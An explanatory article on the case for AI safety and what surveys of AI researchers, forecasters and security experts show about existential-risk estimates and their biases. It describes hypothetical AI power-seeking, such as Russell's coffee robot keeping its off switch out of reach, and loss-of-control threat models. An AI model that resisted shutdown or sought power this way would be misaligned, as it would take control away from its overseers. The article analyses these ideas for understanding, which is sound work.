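# Do AI researchers and users share AI safety concerns, and what does disagreement among experts show?

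## What is the case for AI safety, and whose opinion of it is being counted?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The case for AI safety is the narrower argument that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, above all by pursuing aims its makers did not intend, and that work to prevent this deserves priority now. The worst outcomes it considers are existential risks, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. People who follow the subject often make their own estimate of the probability of such an outcome and call it their P(doom).

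The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version of the case for AI safety in 2012, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell was making a related argument by 2014. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for present-day AI, have both publicly warned about the danger. Other equally able researchers think the case is far-fetched. Counting who accepts it is hard because it has several parts, and people who say they accept it can mean quite different things.

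### The steps of the argument

Broken up, the case runs roughly like this:

1. AI may come to exceed people at most tasks, including tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.
2. The aims of such systems may differ from the aims their makers intended.
3. A system of this kind could gain power and resist correction.
4. The resulting harm could be irreversible.
5. Work done now can reduce the risk.

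The second step needs some explaining because programmers normally train a modern AI system rather than typing an aim into it. A scoring process rewards some of the system's behaviour, and training strengthens whatever inside the system produced that behaviour, which may not be what the trainers had in mind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that learned to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the wider argument, points out that many such examples involve very simple systems and that none shows a mismatch anywhere near large enough to endanger humanity.

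The word "aim" here implies nothing about feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, and that asking whether AI will hate people is a poor guide to what could go wrong.

Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. First, it would become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and accurately model how gaining power would affect those plans. Second, there would be strong incentives to build them. Third, it would be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look good enough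 to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems would seek power in these ways, with large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage). Fifth, this would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost its power. Sixth, this loss would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so the overall figure is their product:

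0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable and raised to above 10% in May 2022. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts five of the six figures but puts the chance of disempowerment spreading to all of humanity at 4% instead of 40% ends up at about half a percent. So might someone who doubts that such systems will exist by 2070. Both would give the same answer in a survey despite agreeing about very little.

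### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation for why a machine built for a harmless task might seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give reason to seek the same few intermediate things, including survival and resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) repeats Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to bring someone a coffee has no fear of death. But if it plans well enough to represent that a switched-off robot delivers no coffee, keeping its off switch out of reach becomes a step in the plan, just like opening the kitchen door. The same reasoning applies to almost any other task, and to seeking money, information and computing power, which help with nearly everything.

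This supports less than it may seem to. Thorstad separates three claims that often share one name. The weakest is that certain things would be useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The strongest, and the one an existential catastrophe requires, is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people and the rule of law matter too. The coffee robot had only one goal, so nothing held it back. Informed people disagree about whether a capable AI system would have anything to hold it back.

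### Irreversible harm, and what can be done about it

For Carlsmith, the real difference between AI and most technology is that a capable AI system that escaped control and sought power would work against the people trying to contain it. A crashed aircraft stays where it fell, and radioactive contamination, though hard to clean up, does not resist the cleanup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly defines loss of control as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

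Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three forms of irreversible harm: extinction, a collapse that people survive but civilisation never recovers from, and permanent disempowerment, which could coexist with material prosperity. They also insist that evidence for one link in the chain leading to such harm is not evidence for the whole chain. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, dated August 2026, evidence of the relevant capabilities is growing, and today's systems have used limited versions of them in certain scenarios, but these capabilities are still insufficient for an actual loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the plausibility shown by existing tests as weak, but attributes this to the tests' immaturity and does not conclude that the risk is low. The case therefore remains largely an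 argument about systems that do not exist yet, which is one reason people can read the same experiments without changing their minds.

The last step, that work done now helps, is logically separate from the others, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves it out. Some people believe that advanced AI is dangerous but that nobody can do much about it until the dangerous systems are closer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, showed AI researchers a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable system would carry out a request literally and miss what the person meant. Of the respondents, 54% rated this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

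### Four meanings of "shares the concern"

People can accept some steps in the case for AI safety and reject others, so "AI researchers share the concern" has at least four meanings. Researchers may give catastrophe a real probability, rank it as their top worry, want more safety research, or want development slowed. Two surveys together cover all four. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a broader set of published researchers in the summer of 2024 and let them answer in their own words.

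| Meaning | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gives catastrophe a real probability | 58% put at least 5% on extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues |
| Ranks it as the top worry | 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control when asked what one thing worried them most | O’Donovan and colleagues |
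| Wants more safety research | 70% thought society should prioritise it more than it does | Grace and colleagues |
| Wants development slowed | 35% would feel most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, 38% with faster | Grace and colleagues |

A headline writer could cite a real survey for either 3% or 70%, and the two figures are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but thinks widespread fake news is practically certain may well name fake news as the bigger worry.

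Support for safety research is the easiest of the four to express. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reproduces the broad definition that respondents saw. It covers research aimed mainly at minimising risks from AI, with examples ranging from long-term existential risk to making algorithms easier for humans to interpret. Respondents could want more of this research without believing that AI might escape human control. The question about pace is also loose, since feeling more optimistic about slower progress is not the same as backing a law to enforce it.

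Even "a real probability" depends on which event is being estimated and under what conditions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median estimate for the period to 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The question covered only mass death, so permanent disempowerment with everyone still alive would not have counted.

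### Other worries about AI

Most public argument about AI concerns other problems, such as misinformation, lost jobs, biased decisions and surveillance. These worries can be serious, and none of them depends on a machine that outclasses people and escapes correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use by people, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It lists loss of control as one kind of malfunction, beside ordinary unreliability.

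When researchers have to choose, they usually pick the other worries. No single worry dominated in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, where 10.6% named malicious use as their greatest worry, 8.8% misinformation, 7.1% jobs, 4.5% bias and 4% privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a similar spread when participants picked their three main concerns out of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. That question covered only 2025 to 2030, so an expert who expects the real danger in the 2040s had good reason to pick other concerns.

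The border is not perfectly clear. Grace and colleagues found that 73% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses. The result could be a catastrophe, but humans would be the ones intending the harm. Readers can therefore learn little about the case for AI safety from a poll showing that people are "worried about AI" until they have read the question.

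### The people behind the numbers

An AI researcher is someone who does technical AI research, but surveys differ in whom they include. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at any of six selective venues (five conferences and a journal) and got 2,778 replies. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 replies from people with papers in an open online repository, a group that included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Neither group consists of experts on AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence".

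Frontier-lab staff work at the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They see new systems before anyone else and earn their living by building them. Their views are hard to pick out in a broad survey. In the O'Donovan sample, for example, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The public hears lab staff's opinions, including their current worry about AI automating AI research, mostly through open letters, resignations and interviews.

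Safety specialists know the arguments about AI risk best, and many of them chose the work because those arguments had already persuaded them. The average P(doom) in this group is therefore almost certain to be high.

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions whose answers are known within a few years. They need no background in AI.

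AI users are people who use the products without building them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and in some countries over half the population uses AI. Users therefore overlap heavily with the last group, the general public, whose opinions are measured by ordinary polls.

Whether more knowledgeable people are less alarmed depends on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked three of these groups how likely it was that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

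### Median and mean

Most of these results are medians, but some are means, and for P(doom) the two can differ widely. Suppose five people estimate the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 20%, which is higher than four of the five estimates. If the highest estimate fell from 80% to 30%, the mean would halve to 10%, while the median would stay at 5%.

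When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of the researchers gave at least 10%. Neither the median nor the mean is the correct summary. The median is the middle answer and ignores how extreme the others are. The mean gives every estimate equal weight, which makes sense if each person is equally likely to be right, but a few very high answers can raise it a lot. The share of people at or above a threshold avoids both problems but depends on the choice of threshold.

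## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

The 5% median and the 16.2% mean come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which is run by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it in the summer of 2022, each time inviting researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 738 researchers replied. In both years the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity.

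The October 2023 wave was nearly four times as large. The team wrote to around 20,000 people. According to Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, this was everyone at the six venues whose contact details they could find. They described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and paid people to take part. About 15% responded. Almost all the questions repeated those of the earlier waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results are fairly easy to compare over time. To keep the questionnaire short, the team showed most questions to only a random part of the sample, so some results rest on 2,704 answers and others on a few hundred.

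### Hope and fear in the same person

AI Impacts asked nearly all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The term means machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad.

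In a survey that Grace and colleagues published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A respondent who answered 75% good, 20% fairly bad and 5% extremely bad could appear in one headline as an optimist and in another as a researcher who fears extinction.

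In 2023, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. A tenth of them put it at 25% or more. The mean was down from 14% in 2022, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Bao and colleagues found the same mixture without asking for probabilities. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, they sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and almost none were indifferent.

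### Three versions of the extinction question

"Extremely bad" is vague, so at the end of the 2023 survey AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three more specific questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity.

| Event to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
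| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Across these questions and the long-run question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Grace found a median of at least 5% in most groups, including researchers who took their first degree in the United States, Europe or Asia, and both academics and people in industry. Those educated in Asia gave somewhat higher figures, while women expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind.

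The question about control is the closest to the case for AI safety, and it received the highest estimates. But a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI can't be more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Different people answered each version, and perhaps naming a way for things to go wrong made the outcome easier to imagine. The gap between 5% and 10% is probably too small to support a conclusion.

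The 100-year limit, however, barely lowered the answers. Either the respondents who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within 100 years, or many of them were not thinking about dates.

Answers varied much more within each version than between versions. For the control question, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points.

### Which steps of the argument do researchers accept?

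In the 2023 survey, most respondents accepted that AI would eventually surpass people. AI Impacts turned each person's estimates into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves, and got a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. When the team asked when all occupations, rather than all tasks, would be automated, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers to the two questions differ so much.

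Researchers can also expect such machines without thinking that current methods will produce them. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people in every area, and 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

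The case for concern also depends on how quickly AI improves after it matches humans, because a sudden leap would leave little time to correct mistakes. AI Impacts described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research and so make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument for this was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But when asked directly, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after reaching high-level machine intelligence. The median for thirty years after was 60%.

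Respondents agreed more about whether AI systems would behave in ways their makers did not intend. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. It found that 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% said the same of often surprising people. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

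The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one of the eleven traits, "take actions to attain power". This is striking because one or two power-seeking systems would have been enough for a yes. But the question was about 2043, four years before the date by which respondents gave even odds of machines matching people at every task, so a researcher could have answered "unlikely" and still worried about what comes later. Even so, power-seeking is one of the premises that Carlsmith's estimate depends on.

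After reading the summary of Russell's argument about machines that follow instructions too literally, 57% of respondents rated the technical problem it describes as harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who rated it much harder.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". They do not appear to be public yet, so the newest published answers to the extinction questions are more than three years old. Some of the forecasts from that earlier survey are already out of date. Respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward.

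The same researchers may be more frightened now, but the one earlier test of that idea does not support it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, two widely signed open letters warned about AI, and the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The median estimates of the chance of extinction did not change, staying at 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control. Only about 150 people answered each of those questions in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a modest shift, though probably not a large one.

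### What worries researchers most?

O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London, think asking AI researchers for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They preferred to ask an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team explains that it valued the answers as evidence of present worries, not as predictions.

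The paper came out in March 2026, but the data are from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses from at least 92 countries. Of these respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the text box. The team sorted their answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer.

Existential risk, which included answers such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", came sixteenth, at 3.4%. Besides malicious use, misinformation and jobs, the categories above it included plain misuse (9.9%), the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), exaggeration of what AI can do (5.1%), the concentration of power in a few companies (3.9%) and systems whose workings nobody can inspect (3.8%). Another 1.4% of answers expressed no concern, such as "Nothing, it's just a software".

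Where existential risk ranks depends partly on how narrowly the categories are drawn. There were separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). If no answer fell into two of these categories, they and existential risk would add up to 12%, more than any single category in the list. But that count is generous, because someone who fears losing a sense of purpose to automation may not expect machines to seize power. Other categories also grow when merged. The team found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. So even by the generous count, more researchers worried mainly about what people will do with AI than about what AI might do by itself.

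AI Impacts got similar results from closed questions in 2023. It asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. It was followed by manipulation of public opinion (79%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%) and worse economic inequality (71%). Respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked, so misinformation did not rank first merely because they had to choose.

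In the O'Donovan survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits exceed or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do in the world.

Whether respondents thought AGI inevitable separated the worried from the unworried more clearly than any other belief. About half (51%) thought it was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not, while hype was the greatest worry for 2% and 10% respectively. The survey did not define AGI, and the comparison cannot establish which belief led to the other. It does fit the argument for existential risk, since a person who doubts that machines will match people has little reason to consider the later steps. Still, most of the researchers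 who thought AGI inevitable were more worried about something else.

### More safety research, and slower progress

Support for safety research is much broader. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,329 researchers about it, and 70% wanted more, a slightly larger share than in 2022. The survey defined safety research broadly, so some respondents may have had everyday problems such as biased software in mind. Some saw a definition that included research on bias among its examples and others saw one that left it out, and the two groups gave almost the same answers. The mention of bias therefore does not explain the support, but this comparison does not show which kind of safety research respondents wanted.

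Far fewer want AI to slow down. AI Impacts asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the most common objection to slowing down, that a careful country or company would fall behind a careless one. Even so, only about a third wanted slower progress, and three times as many respondents wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress.

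In the summer of 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 40% disagreed and 29% agreed. Some of those who disagreed could be happy with the current speed, so the 40% doesn't measure support for a slowdown. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed, but as a group they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry. Expecting AGI seems to lead some researchers to want faster development and others to fear the risks.

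A more recent survey appears to have found much stronger support for restraint. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This would be a large change from the 35% of 2023 if the surveyors chose people in the same way as AI Impacts and asked a similar question. But "frontier" covers only the most capable systems, and a researcher might want those held back while hoping for faster progress in, say, medical imaging. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want a halt. The result gives some reason to think that opinion has moved, but we can't reliably estimate from it how far.

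Sandle also writes that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That unease was already widespread well before 2026, at least in a mild form. A third of the 2023 respondents preferred slower progress and 70% wanted more safety research, which is more people than a small group of campaigners could account for.

### How well do researchers know each other's views?

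These results surprise people, including people in the field, perhaps partly because researchers have a poor idea of what their colleagues think. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", while 16% thought misunderstanding had little or nothing to do with it.

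More than half of one group of respondents thought that concern about AI risk comes largely from confusion, though the sample they were drawn from gave extinction a median probability of 5%. A researcher can hold both opinions. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public, and a researcher may believe that the public fears the wrong things while taking a different danger seriously. But a worried researcher who hears colleagues complain about ignorant alarmism could easily conclude that none of them shares the worry.

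AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Of the respondents, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot. Their forecasts ranged so widely that some of the 44% were probably mistaken about the typical researcher's view.

Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022. They asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their opinions on disputed questions and for a guess at how the whole group would answer. The largest errors were about scale. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues believed bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues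 thought ideas from linguistics still mattered.

36% of the respondents agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure cannot be compared directly with the AI Impacts medians, because "plausibly" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. It is useful mainly because it shows that over a third of the researchers already took the possibility seriously before ChatGPT existed, when the press paid far less attention to the subject.

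### Safety leaders, risk experts and national security professionals

Estimates of the risk vary considerably depending on which experts are asked. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among ordinary AI researchers.

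The organisers did not limit the question to AI, and some respondents were thinking of other causes of disaster, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. So the 25% is not quite a P(doom) in the usual sense. It also comes from people who already work on such risks, so a high figure is unsurprising.

When asked where the field should direct more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. As a group, they leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by a misaligned AI, the central danger in the case for AI safety. This came almost entirely from those who expected AGI after 2032. Only 15% put technical safety research among the areas most in need of significantly more resources, well behind advocacy and policy. The question was about changing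 the current division of resources, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets the right share. Still, people with a high P(doom) evidently do not always want more technical work on alignment.

Experts in other surveys disagree more about the size of the risk than about whether faster AI progress increases it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to explain their forecasts, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first. In a scenario where AI advances rapidly, the experts attributed roughly two thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI.

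The 272 experts in the study, who came from industry, academia, government and the wider community, had scattered priorities for the years up to 2030 but were rather alarmed overall. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), they regarded AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. They also placed catastrophic risks from AI far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk, according to MIT Sloan. Much of that danger came from people misusing AI to hack systems or design biological weapons, so the result supports concern about catastrophe in general more than the narrower fear of losing control of AI.

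The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed national security practitioners in the United States, who would have to deal with a catastrophe caused by AI. Their decisions depend on what they think AI can do, whether or not they are right. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the institute's summary of the results, 61% put the chance of such a catastrophe at or above the limit they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI.

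Unlike the AI Impacts questions, this figure measures whether people consider the danger too great for the course they are on. It doesn't measure how high the probability is. A person who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and thinks the true chance is 2% falls into the 61%, while a person who would accept 20% and expects 10% does not. Respondents answered before several cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, is sure that these would have influenced the results.

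| Meaning of "shares the concern" | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives catastrophe a real probability | AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Medians of 5% or 10% for extinction or similar; 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question |
| | Language researchers, May and June 2022 (NLP Community Metasurvey) | 36% thought a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century |
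| | 59 leaders in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 |
| | US national security professionals, 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology) | 61% put the risk at or above their own limit for pushing on |
| Ranks it as the top worry | AI researchers, June and July 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
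| Wants more safety research | AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 70% wanted society to prioritise it more |
| | 58 leaders in work on existential risk, February 2026 | 15% chose technical safety research as an area most in need of significantly more resources |
| Wants development slowed | AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
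| | AI researchers, June and July 2024 (Tech Brew) | About 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, 29% supported it |
| | AI researchers, reported November 2026 (Sandle) | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development |

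## How far can the survey numbers be trusted?

In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed 20,066 researchers, and 2,778 of them answered. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer, and that the questions led people towards alarmed answers. They also point out that small changes in wording shift some forecasts by decades, that few respondents had thought much about the subject, and that the survey's funders already took the danger seriously. Much of this applies equally to the University College London (UCL) survey, in which so few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

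### The people who did not answer

Participation bias is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. It could be large here. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents, about 1,389 people, gave extinction or something similar a chance of 5% or more. If everyone who ignored the email would have answered zero, the share giving 5% or more would fall from half to about 7% (1,389 of 20,066).

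More exact figures change this only slightly. Grace and colleagues report that 1,607 emails bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses, and that 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. That makes about 1,600 people, or just under 9% of those contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from that 9%, if none of the researchers who didn't reply would have said 5% or more, to 94%, if all of them would have, and we can learn almost nothing from a range that wide.

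Narrowing the range requires guessing how strongly people's opinions affect their willingness to answer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). About 40% of respondents had given an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. If these worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano found such a large effect implausible because the emails announced a survey about progress in AI. He thought a factor of 1.5 was more realistic, which would put the true share at 30% if worried researchers were more likely to answer, or 50% if they were less likely.

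The same calculation applies to the 5% threshold. In the survey, 58% of researchers were at or above it. The true share would be 10% only if worried researchers were about twelve times as likely to answer as other researchers. If they were just 1.4 times as likely, the true share would be below half, and so the median would be below 5%. Response bias could therefore change the exact median much more easily than it could overturn the finding that many researchers see a real risk.

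Grace and colleagues checked for bias by looking up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The team concluded that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems generous for industry.

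These gaps affect the results only if the underrepresented groups hold different views. The gap was widest between industry and academia, but both gave the same median estimate for extinction. Women gave less extreme forecasts, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their views could shift the result only a little. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, so more responses from them would probably have raised the overall figure.

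The evidence on whether seniority affects the answers is mixed. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys probably attract junior people, who get less email. Respondents with more than 1,000 citations answered much like everyone else, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but the share was 48% among those with at least twenty years in their current field.

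None of these comparisons can detect differences of opinion between people whose public records are alike. For example, two professors might be the same age, work in the same country and have the same number of citations, but one finds talk of extinction silly and deletes the survey email, while the other answers it.

Grace replied to this worry in October 2025. The invitation did not mention risk, so most recipients had little reason to delete it on those grounds. But it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out the connection to risk. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Before any reminders went out, the response rate was 8% or 9% whichever logos appeared.

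Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Dropout before the first answer is a bigger concern, because another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could read the first three pages, and the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 left in disapproval and would have given less than 5%, counting them would lower the share at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. Grace thinks that many of them left before reaching the third page.

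Grace's best evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result comes from the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of such machines, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents had thought about the subject a great deal. However, we can't know from this how many committed sceptics stayed away. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Twelve replied, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

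Grace also points out that a response rate of 15% is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median of 26%, and would predict about 10% for a survey with over 20,000 invitations. A commenter under Grace's earlier post countered that several leading medical journals require at least 60% to publish a survey. Both are right, since a low response rate can be normal and the results can still be biased.

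Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results would reflect who becomes an AI researcher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, notes that familiarity with the technical difficulties could raise researchers' estimates of the risk, while their choice of career could lower them. People who think AI is likely to end in disaster may choose other work.

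### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. "Many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," he told Scientific American. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answers given on that assumption could support alarming conclusions.

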